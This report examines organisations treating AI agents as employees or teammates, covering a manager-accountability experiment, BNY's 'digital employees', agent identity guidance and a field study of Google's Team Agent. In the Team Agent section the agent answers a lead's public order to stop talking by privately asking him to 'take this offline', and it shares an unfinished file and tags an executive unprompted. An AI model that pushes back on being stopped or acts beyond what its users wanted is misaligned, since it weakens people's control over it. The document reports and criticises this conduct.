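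As a remedy, the researchers propose giving each AI agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, explained in Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired", so a person has to be responsible for the process. The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the three groups read that a named person would answer for ALEX-3's mistakes. Adding a group that did would show whether a clear owner brings accuracy back up, or whether managers check less carefully even when they know they will be held to account.

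Uncertainty about responsibility also arises in firms that don't use the word "employee". *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible for failures as companies give AI systems more autonomy. A system that acts by itself could create much the same problem even if it is called a tool.

### How the result lost its condition

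BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which announces a Harvard Business Review article by members of the team, says that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who thought of AI as an employee identified 18% fewer errors. It also reports the 9- and 8-point changes in accountability. It doesn't mention that these results apply only to managers at firms with AI agents on their organization chart. More than 1,200 managers took the survey, but the 18% figure comes from a comparison of perhaps 120 people.

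The 16% and 18% figures probably describe slightly different measures. The 16% is the fall in F1, which counts false alarms as well as missed errors, although the draft's summary calls it "error catching". The phrase "18% fewer errors" seems to refer to recall. In the March draft, recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%, so a small change in the analysis could produce 18%. The 17% in the later version could come from a similar revision. The underlying estimate is too uncertain for the differences between these percentages to be meaningful.

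Some press accounts mentioned the condition but did not make it clear. The Star described an experiment "involving dozens of companies with AI employees", which suggests that all the managers worked at such firms, although most did not. HCAMag's article opens with a claim about managers in general and explains only later that the label barely mattered for most of them. It also says that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny, but in the March draft's full sample, managers were equally accurate with the human employee and the AI tool. The State of Brand and Krass both state the condition, and Krass adds that the overall differences were not statistically significant.

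In the March draft, the findings about morale come from the survey, not the experiment. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee tended to report more concern about their jobs and less trust in how the company would use AI. This is a correlation, and firms that use such language may also be the ones planning to automate more work. Yet in their own summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list the erosion of professional identity and trust among the findings of a randomised experiment. Rework, a business website, similarly says that humanising AI lowered trust and raised fear of replacement.

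The experiment found no effect on job insecurity. About 21% of the tool group worried that AI might threaten their jobs, and the AI employee label changed this by less than one percentage point. This result doesn't support the claim that the label causes the fear. It also doesn't show that the practice is harmless, because one paragraph about an imaginary colleague may be too little to make anyone fear for their job.

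The experiment found that calling AI an employee did not increase adoption, but about 90% of managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools at work, which left little room for an increase. Several accounts also say that the label fails to increase adoption, but this might not hold for a more reluctant workforce.

Kropp's advice is milder than the headline of the Harvard Business Review article. He told Fortune that the team was only telling companies to be aware of how putting AI on their organisational charts or naming it changes people's behaviour, not to avoid doing either.

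### Experiments in which people took more of the responsibility

A set of studies published in April 2026 seems to contradict the accountability result. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues asked people to consider a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team paired a person with either another person or an AI system, and the scenario didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated the first person's responsibility on a 100-point scale, in some cases imagining that they were that person and in others judging someone else.

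Across four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, people assigned between 7 and 14 points more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. In the first study, participants gave themselves about 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The difference was largest in the second study, when participants judged someone else after a serious error (66 points against 51). It was nearly as large for a minor filing error, and it also appeared when people had to take the responsibility themselves, which they might be expected to avoid.

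Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. They also tested two other explanations, that people felt their self-worth was threatened and that they thought AI lacked a mind, but neither accounted for the effect. The results were consistent across four studies, which is reassuring, but all four used imaginary bank loans, and the team did not register its plans in advance. Accepting responsibility also had no consequences for the participants.

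The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while the Wiles experiment mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. A manager could take more responsibility for an AI employee's mistake than for a human colleague's and still take less than she would for an AI tool's. The situations also differed. Nyilasy's participants were on a team in which either side might have caused the harm, while Wiles's managers were supervisors who knew who had written the drafts and had the job of finding the errors.

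Wiles and colleagues also included a human employee, which allows a comparison closer to Nyilasy's. At firms without AI agents on a chart, managers held themselves about 4 points more accountable for ALEX-3's drafts than for Alex's. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small and not statistically significant. At firms with AI agents on a chart, the estimate is about 6 points in the opposite direction.

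Perceived autonomy might explain that reversal. If people take responsibility for an AI system's mistakes because they see it as constrained, then giving the software a title, a manager and six months on the team could weaken the effect by making it seem more independent. Neither set of experiments tested this. Nyilasy and colleagues varied whether the partner was an AI, but not what they called the AI, and the March draft from Wiles and colleagues has no measure of how autonomous ALEX-3 seemed to managers.

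## Companies that gave AI agents employee records, logins and managers

Outside experiments, an AI agent called an employee may also get an employee record, a login and a manager. Lattice, which sells human resources software, and BNY (the Bank of New York Mellon) both announced arrangements of this kind. Lattice dropped its plan after three days, and BNY had nearly 140 "digital employees" in 2026.

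### Lattice's employee records

On 9 July 2024 Lattice announced that its customers would be able to keep records of AI agents in the same system as their staff records. Sarah Franklin, its chief executive, wrote in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment* (2024) that these "digital workers" would have official employee records. They would be onboarded, trained and given goals, performance metrics, access to systems and a manager, "just as any person would be". A picture of the product showed an AI agent called Piper on an organisational chart.

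The plan provoked a backlash. Rogelberg (2024), in *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI 'workers'*, reported that technology executives complained that the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". On 12 July, Lattice added a note to its announcement saying that the idea had raised questions "that have no answers yet" and that the company would "not further pursue digital workers in the product".

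The next month Franklin told HR Brew (2024), a trade publication, that people had misunderstood. She said the new type of record would have distinguished AI from human staff. Agents would have appeared in a different colour on the chart, with their goals visible to colleagues and a clear statement of who was responsible for overseeing them. The aim is reasonable but hard to reconcile with "just as any person would be". A software register that named each entry's owner would have served the same purpose and probably upset fewer people.

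Lattice withdrew the plan before anyone could find out whether the records improved oversight. The complaint Rogelberg reported was about respect for human staff, not who would check the software's work. A record alone would not have restricted an agent. It could have listed the databases an agent was allowed to open, but the databases would have had to enforce the list.

### BNY's digital employees

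BNY had over 100 digital employees in late 2025, according to its *AI In the Next Phase*. By February 2026 it had 134, working alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Microsoft gives a figure of nearly 140, but it supplies the bank with cloud computing and AI software and so has an interest in the project looking successful.

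BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, explained the term on a call covered in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). BNY bundles several AI agents into what it calls a solution. A solution becomes a digital employee when the bank gives it a login and an email address, so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". The term therefore marks a technical difference between two kinds of software at BNY. According to Microsoft, each digital employee also has an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory, and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that they have no names, unlike ALEX-3 in the experiment.

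The digital employees have narrow jobs. One repairs cross-border payments that have faulty addresses. It uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a human to review. Another handles clients' questions about payments. If a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the software gathers the records and drafts a reply for a human manager to approve. Others write code patches, which also need a manager's approval, according to Morris (2025), in *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution*.

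Microsoft reports that payment checks which once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. These figures measure speed and backlog, not how carefully people review the software's work. If the 30 seconds includes human review, the reviewer has very little time to notice a mistake.

Supervisors at BNY can watch a live dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approvals. The payments team noticed that reviewers were sending back some correct responses out of habit, because they were used to the old way of working. The team responded with coaching, recalibration and retraining, as it would have with a new hire. It may have been right about the cause, but a falling rejection rate could also mean that reviewers are missing errors. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's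 Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that reviewers who rarely overrule an agent may be rubber-stamping its work, and that very quick reviews may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the system. BNY would need to check that its reviewers still reject responses that are wrong.

A named supervisor may not personally check an agent's work. Rachel Lewis, whom Picker and Shah describe as the bank's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees and thousands of people. She can answer for the digital employees' work, but she can hardly read all of it.

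### What an account of its own changes

Suppose a firm lets Heath Ledger, the invoice agent from the earlier example, use its manager's login. The firm's other systems then treat the agent as the manager. It can open any file she can, including those unrelated to invoices. If she can release payments, so can the agent, unless something else stops it. The logs record everything under her name, so after a wrong payment somebody has to work out whether she or the software made it. The quickest way to cut the agent off also locks her out.

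A firm that treats the agent as an employee would normally start by opening a separate account for it, so the logs show which actions were the agent's. Next, the firm decides what the account may do. Security specialists recommend "least privilege", giving an account only the access its task requires. For Heath Ledger, that would include invoices and purchase orders but not payroll. BNY limits its digital employees' access to data by team, according to Morris.

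The firm then names a supervisor and decides which actions need approval. Many finance departments already require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. Software can enforce that rule between an agent and its manager only if they have separate logins. Finally, when the agent malfunctions or the firm replaces it, the firm closes the agent's account without interrupting the manager's work. BNY plans a structured "offboarding" for digital employees when a better version is available.

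In an intermediate arrangement, the agent has its own identity, but a user grants it limited authority. The user approves a request, and the system issues a token, a piece of data that other systems check to determine what its holder may do. The token can, for example, expire after an hour and cover only the user's calendar, and the logs can record both the agent and the person it was acting for. This suits a personal assistant better than a full account. BNY's payments software has more use for its own account because it works for a whole team around the clock.

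A separate account does not guarantee tight control, because an agent with its own login and access to everything is more dangerous than one confined to a junior clerk's account. The employee model also fits some software badly. IMDA says current login systems are generally designed for a single individual and do not work well for agents that act for several users with different permissions or that create other agents. A BNY digital employee is a bundle of agents, so unless the bank logs each one separately, it might be able to tell which digital employee made a mistake but not which agent within it.

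### Official guidance on agent identity

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper on how organisations should identify AI agents and control their access. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and researchers for advice and did not set any rules. Their questions include how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how to revoke an agent's credentials, and how to trace its actions back to a person who authorised them.

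Booth and colleagues write of "software and AI agents" and call an agent a "non-human entity". They want access systems to be able to distinguish agents from people, while Vince wants software that operates as a human would. These aims are compatible as long as the bank's systems, and the people who receive its emails, can tell which accounts belong to software.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST plans a project to demonstrate the controls in practice. In a post that draws on the responses, NIST notes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades, which suggests that agents need familiar security measures more than a new status.

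NIST's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now calls AI agents "SI agents", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. It defines them in almost the same words as the concept paper, as systems that can make decisions and take action with limited human supervision. The controls under discussion are also the same.

Singapore's guidance is more specific. IMDA launched its framework in January 2026 and updated it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. IMDA recommends that organisations give each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify, and that they issue and track these identities centrally so they can remove any they no longer need. Permissions should be narrow and normally expire. As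 a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Organisations already use identity and access controls to hold people accountable, and IMDA argues for extending these controls to agents. This borrows much of the employee model, although IMDA's advice on identity refers to them only as "agents". The advice on ownership is the weakest part. IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a "supervising agent", which may itself be software. If a department owns an agent, everyone in it may assume that somebody else is watching, and if a supervising agent owns it, someone still has to be responsible for the supervising agent. Elsewhere the framework is clear that the deploying organisation and the people overseeing its agents remain accountable, but a firm that wants this to work in practice should put a person's name in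 the register.

### Which controls need the word "employee"

A firm can give any software a separate account, narrow permissions, an approval step and a closing date. Two companies in IMDA's framework have controls much like BNY's without presenting their agents as staff. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to read customers' financial documents and draft memos on where their wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and they have no authority to make decisions. Human reviewers give the final approval. IMDA describes the software as an "agentic AI system" that provides "decision support only".

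Dayos, an automation company, sorts requests to its internal IT helpdesk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These criteria are arguably a better guide to oversight than a job title, because the same agent needs much closer checking on some requests than on others.

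A company can also make a person answerable for an agent without calling the agent an employee. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for using the system responsibly and making sure people oversee it. The team that built the system watches for changes in the underlying AI model, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

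Some of BNY's arrangements, including the employee numbers and avatars, result more from calling the agents employees. The avatars probably contribute nothing to oversight, but an employee number might if it brings the agent under procedures that the firm would otherwise apply only to people.

### The case for treating agents as employees

The best argument for the employee model is that firms already know how to supervise, restrict and dismiss staff. They have directories of who works for them, managers who expect to answer for their teams, and rules about who may approve what. In many companies, the IT department opens an account when someone is added to the human resources system and closes it when they are removed. A firm that puts its agents through the same process gets a good deal of control without inventing new procedures. Franklin made a version of this argument when she told SHRM,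 a professional body for human resources managers, that companies needed "transparent, responsible practices around hiring AI".

Giving agents employee records matters most where the realistic alternative is no system at all. Employees can set up agents faster than a security team can list them, and IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. Listing 140 agents in the staff directory, each with a supervisor, is clearly safer than letting them run under the logins of whoever installed them, even if the directory's categories don't quite fit.

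The weakness of managing agents as employees is that discipline works differently on software. Dismissing a careless clerk removes the clerk's access to the firm's systems, and the possibility of dismissal gives other clerks a reason to be careful. Closing an agent's account removes its access but doesn't deter other agents. A warning or a poor appraisal has no effect on an agent unless someone changes its instructions, its permissions or the model it runs on. A new clerk probably won't share the old one's bad habits, but a replacement agent with the same model and instructions will tend to make the same mistakes.

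Experience with staff can also mislead a supervisor about when to reduce checks on an agent. Managers reasonably check a new hire's work less after six good months. But an agent that has worked well for six months may start to behave differently the day after its supplier updates the model. Its owner therefore needs to know about updates and test the agent again, which few managers have had to do for a person.

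The human owner that Wiles and colleagues recommend for each agent can do the useful parts of a supervisor's job without these complications. The owner decides what the agent may do, arranges the checks, and answers to the firm when something goes wrong. Unlike the agent, the owner can be embarrassed or lose a bonus or a job. The owner needs the authority to shut the agent down and enough time to look at what it does, and the firm has to appoint a successor when the owner leaves. On balance, having a named owner seems the better approach. If a firm's staff directory is its only well-run register, it might still sensibly start by listing agents there, provided that it marks them as software.

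### How much the two companies can show

Comparing Lattice with BNY can't show what effect the label had. Lattice was selling a category to other companies' human resources departments and never put it into use, while BNY was describing software it runs itself.

BNY's experience alone also can't show what the label does, because the bank chose both the software and the words. It had previously tried to fix payments with scripted programs that followed every screen step by step, and Lewis told Microsoft that maintaining them meant people were "effectively doing two jobs instead of one". The digital employees that replaced them used more capable technology and also came with a new name, new accounts and new supervisors. BNY also puts any proposed agent through a sixteen-step process of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations. Because it clears most US Treasury bills, the bank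 would probably insist on human review of payment corrections whatever it called the software.

The label could still be weakening that review. BNY's AI agents have the kind of formal structure around them that was associated with less accurate checking in the experiment. The bank could find out by repeating the experiment with its own payment reviewers, without changing the agents' accounts, permissions or supervisors. Comparing digital employees with the bank's other AI solutions would be easier, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the label, because digital employees also differ in having a login and an email address.

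The label may have more influence on whether BNY uses software in place of people. Some of the digital employees do jobs that people did a year earlier, according to Picker and Shah, although Vince said in October 2025 that the bank did not think of AI adoption in terms of changes in headcount. BNY is now developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding when to use a digital employee instead of hiring a person or a contractor. Michelle O'Reilly, its head of talent, told Microsoft that the answer is sometimes unclear, and that her team wants managers to describe the work and have a system recommend one of the three. A manager who has to choose between three kinds of worker will consider software for every vacancy, which might not happen if software were something the IT department bought, though a company could compare software with hiring whatever it called the software.

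## An AI teammate in more than 20 teams at a technology company

Team Agent, an AI agent built at Google, had the job of helping a whole team work together, which is much vaguer than the narrow jobs BNY gave its digital employees, such as repairing payment addresses. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when more than 20 teams at a large, unnamed technology company used Team Agent over five months.

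Team Agent had its own service account, so a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. It could post in group chats, comment on shared documents, search code, report software bugs and schedule meetings. People could tag it to request these actions, but it could also act unprompted, for example by scheduling a meeting if a chat suggested that people needed one. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate and not just a tool.

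The developers also built in some limits. Everyone on a team signed a consent form before the agent joined, and an administrator chose which folders it could open by default. Adding the tag #NoAgent to a message or document stopped the agent from reading it.

In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The findings rest on what these users remembered, and all of them worked at one company where staff were used to trying new AI. Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although they did not choose the participants or analyse the interviews. No team used the same software without it being described as a teammate, so the study can't separate the effect of the teammate role from that of the software.

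### A colleague's access without a colleague's discretion

One user had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When someone in the chat asked how it was going, the user said it was looking good, and Team Agent posted a link to it. The user had not wanted anyone to see it yet. The agent probably broke no access rule, since the file was in a folder it could open. A human colleague with the same access would probably have let the user decide when to share it.

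In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, though fixing bugs is not an executive's job. Elsewhere, it mistook differences between successive versions of documents for errors and left a string of comments that took up many developers' time the next morning.

The word "teammate" didn't directly cause any of these mistakes. Software called a tool would have posted the same link if it had had the same access and freedom to act unprompted. But the developers gave the agent both partly because they had set out to build a teammate.

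The role had a more direct effect when an engineering lead used a channel the whole team could read to tell Team Agent to stop talking. The agent sent the lead a private message saying "as a team member I would appreciate you take this offline". The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and another user took the message as a sign that the agent had feelings. The paper does not report whether the agent stopped talking. People need to be able to stop an agent wherever it is causing a problem, and a persona that makes this feel rude weakens their control.

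Some users moved sensitive conversations, including discussions about hiring, to chats that the agent could not read. Others said they felt watched. Qadri and colleagues point out that the agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, and they attribute the discomfort to the agent taking part in conversations and presenting itself as a peer. This is plausible, but unlike email, the agent also sent people private messages about their tone, including one about a sarcastic joke it had treated as serious. Moving to another chat keeps a conversation from the agent only if everyone remembers to move, and colleagues who stay in the old chat may miss the discussion.

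One user described a "bystander effect". When someone asked for help in the group chat and the agent reacted, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and didn't help. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues may likewise have checked ALEX-3's drafts less carefully because they thought the job already belonged to someone else. A single anecdote can't establish that, but it suggests that making an agent's messages look different from a person's could be an easy remedy.

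### Tool, intern, apprentice or teammate

Users disagreed about what Team Agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". A user elsewhere compared it to ordinary coding software and said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Others called it a failing apprentice, a talkative intern or a new hire. Several people disliked its attempts at friendship. Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* reports a similar concern from the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson, whose recent work suggests that the teammate label may make people less willing to work with AI agents.

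It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. A user from the team that had given it a name compared it to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". The same user had asked it to respond less often. It agreed, but the user had no idea where in its memory the change had gone. A human colleague who agrees to talk less will usually remember agreeing, but with software, a visible setting would be more reassuring than a reply saying it will change.

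Users also disagreed about whether the agent should correct them. Some resented it telling them what to do, and one said that giving feedback on people's work was a manager's job and should never be an agent's. Others wanted it to challenge them. One manager thought it would be useful if the agent pointed out bad behaviour in the team chat that nobody else was willing to mention.

How carefully people used the agent sometimes varied with what they compared it to. One team treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chats, where members could correct its mistakes. This is some evidence that comparing an agent to a member of staff can encourage closer checking, at least if that person is new, whereas ALEX-3 had supposedly been on the team for six months. But another user noticed that people who would patiently explain something to a junior colleague expected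 the agent to be useful immediately. One person began to ignore the agent after learning not to trust it, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

Team Agent's uneven abilities made it harder to judge how far to trust it. It once found a bug in a way that a user thought no human would have tried, yet it regularly misread ordinary conversations. Colleagues could not safely generalise from what they had seen it do. They can with people, because someone who is very good at one part of a job is usually at least passable at the rest.

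### What people mean by keeping the final decision

Team Agent's users were working out what it was after they had started using it, but designers and developers often face that question before anyone uses a system. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about large language models, the kind of AI model that most AI agents run on. The distinction between "tool" and "teammate" emerged from their answers without the interviewers suggesting it.

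Participants generally accepted a model as a tool when a person reviewed its output and made the final decision. "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine," a software engineer said. They became hesitant when a model seemed more like a teammate and they could no longer say who owned the outcome. Brainstorming was an exception, because nobody had to act on the ideas. Some teams made a system acceptable by narrowing its task or adding reviews until a person was visibly in control. When they couldn't do that, they often dropped the system, even if they thought it would perform well.

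These interviews suggest that how people categorise a system affects whether they deploy it. But the participants used "tool" as shorthand for a setup in which a person makes the decisions, and teams had to create that setup before the word was accurate. Someone who only hears a system called a tool can't be sure that a person is making the decisions.

Five of the 16 workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* worked in finance and used software that approved or rejected loan applications. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Two other bankers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought these circumstances should have counted, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result. The paper uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations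 where a worker has to answer for an outcome that the system partly or entirely decided.

The imbalance was less obvious in management jobs. A recruiting director could reject the software's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The director formally kept the final decision, which is what the designers and developers wanted from a tool, but had a constant incentive to accept the recommendation, because that took no effort and rejecting it meant explaining the choice to the team.

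The study is small, and each arrangement appeared mostly in one industry, so either the arrangement or the industry could explain what workers said. Many of the systems also differed from Team Agent. Loan and scheduling software can take over decisions without anyone presenting it as a colleague, so avoiding the word "teammate" is not enough to keep people in charge.

A larger survey found wide support for leaving people accountable. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked 732 Microsoft employees how much they valued various qualities in a human co-worker, and another 802 how much they valued them in an AI. In 59% of the explanations about AI for the qualities most closely tied to responsibility, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people. Respondents who felt that working with AI was more like working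 with a co-worker placed slightly more value on AI that owned outcomes and shared credit, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each step up in that feeling. This is only a correlation, and people who expect more of AI may be quicker to see it as a co-worker.

### The case against both words

Qadri and colleagues conclude that "tool" and "teammate" are both misleading. They argue that with a traditional tool, a person starts the action, sets its limits and is responsible for the result. Team Agent started actions itself, assigned work by tagging people and commented on their behaviour. Calling it a tool would imply that a company could install it without changing how anyone works.

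Qadri and colleagues object to "teammate" because teams rely on concern for reputation, shame and pressure from colleagues to hold people accountable, and none of these works on an agent. They would instead treat agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", which can act within an organisation but has no personal stake in it and little grasp of its unwritten rules.

The objection to "teammate" is convincing. The objection to "tool" depends on a rather narrow idea of a tool, since most people would call a spam filter a tool even though it acts without anyone asking. DeMott's legal view of software as the instrument of whoever uses it doesn't require the user to start every action. But it does require a user, and nobody asked Team Agent to tag the vice-president, so responsibility could lie with the people whose chat prompted it, the administrator who set its access, or the developers.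 The company may have to answer to outsiders in any case, but calling the agent a tool doesn't make clear which employees should have prevented the mistake.

Researchers also use "teammate" loosely. Qadri and colleagues cite *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a review of 53 experiments. In nearly half of them, one person gave instructions to one AI system. Results from such experiments may not apply to an agent that nine people share.

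Even when people choose to call an agent a teammate, they may not find it useful. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, put an agent called Alex Ivy into 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. In some teams it challenged quick agreement, and in others it encouraged quieter members to speak. Students called the encouraging version a teammate more often but rated it less helpful throughout. The experiment varied the agent's behaviour and not its label, so it can't show the label's effect.

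### Permissions, hierarchy and earned autonomy

Qadri and colleagues propose permissions designed for agents, visible markers on agents' actions, and an easy way to undo them. When Team Agent made a series of edits to a shared document, people had trouble isolating and reversing them. A permission designed for agents might let an agent read a draft but require the owner's approval before it posts a link. That would have protected the unfinished poster, which ordinary folder access failed to do.

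Fixed rules also have drawbacks. The developers had stopped the agent from using private conversations in group chats, and some users found that this made it less helpful. They wanted it to act on what they had told it privately without repeating it, as a good project manager would. One user pointed out that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share widely.

The researchers also want companies to state where an agent stands in the hierarchy and who is responsible for what it does. This would help the team where nine people give instructions. The agent doesn't need its own rank, since the company could name one person whose instructions override everyone else's.

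Their third main proposal is that agents should earn autonomy in steps, starting with tasks that people request and acting unprompted once they have proved reliable. One user complained that Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". The idea is sensible, but the researchers have not tested it. It also borrows from how firms treat new staff, although they warn against simply fitting agents into structures made for people.

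An agent's good record on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another, particularly when its abilities are as uneven as Team Agent's. It would therefore be safer to extend autonomy one task at a time. For example, an agent that had filed accurate bug reports on request for a month could start filing them unprompted but still need approval before tagging a vice-president.

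## AI agents sold as labour and taxed as capital

Much of the talk of AI as employees and teammates comes from the companies that sell it. Microsoft has marketed "autonomous agents" as a way to "scale your team". Amazon Web Services, through its customer service product Amazon Connect, has called the next phase of AI "intelligent teammates", according to Wiles and colleagues. Under American tax law, a firm that pays for an AI agent is buying equipment, software or a service, whatever the seller calls it. The difference between that and paying wages can be calculated in dollars.

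### Why vendors talk about work

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the sales argument most explicitly at a company conference in 2025. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said (transcribed in O'Reilly, 2025, *Jet Planes for the Mind*). Huang argued that Excel and Word are tools because people use them, whereas AI can use tools itself. For example, a coding agent uses a code editor, and in a robotaxi an "AI chauffeur" uses a car.

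Huang also gave the commercial reason. He put the market for IT tools at about a trillion dollars. The Congressional Budget Office expects the US government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and the wages themselves are several times larger than the tax. A vendor that can persuade customers to pay for an agent out of the salary budget therefore has far more money to compete for.

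O'Reilly, a technology publisher, objects that a lot of older software would pass Huang's test. Amazon's website searches a catalogue of millions of items, calls on other programs to calculate tax and take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse staff and drivers. People used to do that work. O'Reilly called such programs "workers" in 2016, and he thinks Huang makes the market for AI look bigger by defining the market for tools too narrowly. His point about older software is a good objection to the claim that AI is the first software to do work. He also argues that AI is still a tool because a human starts and supervises the job, but that argument is weaker now that agents such as Team Agent start some tasks unprompted.

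### Charging for work

Business software vendors have often charged for each person who uses the product, so they lose revenue if the product replaces its users. Suppose the vendor of Heath Ledger, the invoice agent, charges $100 a month for each clerk with access, and the agent works so well that the firm goes from ten clerks to four. The vendor's monthly revenue from that firm falls from $1,000 to $400.

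The vendor could charge for the work instead. If the firm receives 2,000 invoices a month, the vendor might ask for $1.50 per invoice, $2 for each one that a manager approves without correction, or a flat $3,000 a month for the agent. With 1,500 clean approvals, all three come to $3,000, but they give people different reasons to check the agent's work. Under the first, the firm pays even for invoices the agent got wrong. The second is meant to charge only for good results, but the firm also pays for any bad match that a manager approves. The flat fee is closest to a salary and the easiest to compare with one, and it leaves the vendor with no immediate loss when the agent makes a mistake.

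A contract could change how software is overseen, whatever the vendor calls it. A firm that pays by outcome would benefit from auditing a sample of approved invoices, because approval alone doesn't show that the match was right.

### Whether the sales language changed what firms did

Some firms have deployed agents quickly. The cruise line Virgin Voyages went from 50 agents to more than 1,500 in four months, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*. ServiceNow, a business software company, says its software resolves more than 90% of the company's own basic IT support requests without human help. But these firms may have bought agents simply because the agents worked and were cheap. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of staff, because one person may use dozens.

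Microsoft's 2025 survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, which PYMNTS also cites, has the same problem. 46% of leaders said their companies were using agents to automate whole processes, and 28% of managers planned to hire someone to manage teams of people and AI. This suggests that agents were changing the jobs firms wanted to fill, but not that the word "teammate" contributed to the change.

In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were keener to adopt it, but so were managers whose leaders presented it as a tool. This fits the experiment, which found no effect on adoption. If anything, it suggests that vendors don't need to describe AI as labour to make managers want it. The survey doesn't show whether that description affects the executives who set hiring budgets.

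O'Reilly expects executives who see AI as a worker to automate what their companies already do, and those who see it as a tool to push staff towards new and harder problems. He offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible, particularly at a company like BNY, which is building a formal process for choosing between a digital employee and a human one. Cases where companies change their minds are also hard to interpret. Lattice dropped its digital workers before any customer could use them, so its reversal did not affect whom customers employed. A firm that replaces staff with agents and later rehires people may simply have found that the software was worse than it expected.

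### A clerk and an agent at the same price

Suppose an American company can pay $100,000 a year either to a clerk or to a vendor whose AI agent does the same work. If it hires the clerk, it also owes the employer's share of payroll tax, which is 6.2% for Social Security plus 1.45% for Medicare, or 7.65% in total, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*. The company can deduct either cost from its taxable profit, which saves it 21 cents on the dollar at the federal corporate rate.

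| | Clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or annual fee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer payroll tax | $7,650 | $0 |
| Cost before corporate tax | $107,650 | $100,000 |
| Saving from the deduction | $22,607 | $21,000 |
| Cost after corporate tax | $85,043 | $79,000 |

The clerk costs about $6,000 more after tax. The vendor could raise its fee to $107,650 before hiring became cheaper. The example leaves out state taxes, health insurance, pensions and the time spent supervising the clerk or the agent, and some of these would matter more than the payroll tax.

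The gap is a smaller share of pay in highly paid jobs, because in 2026 the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings. On a $300,000 salary, the employer would owe $15,789, or about 5.3%.

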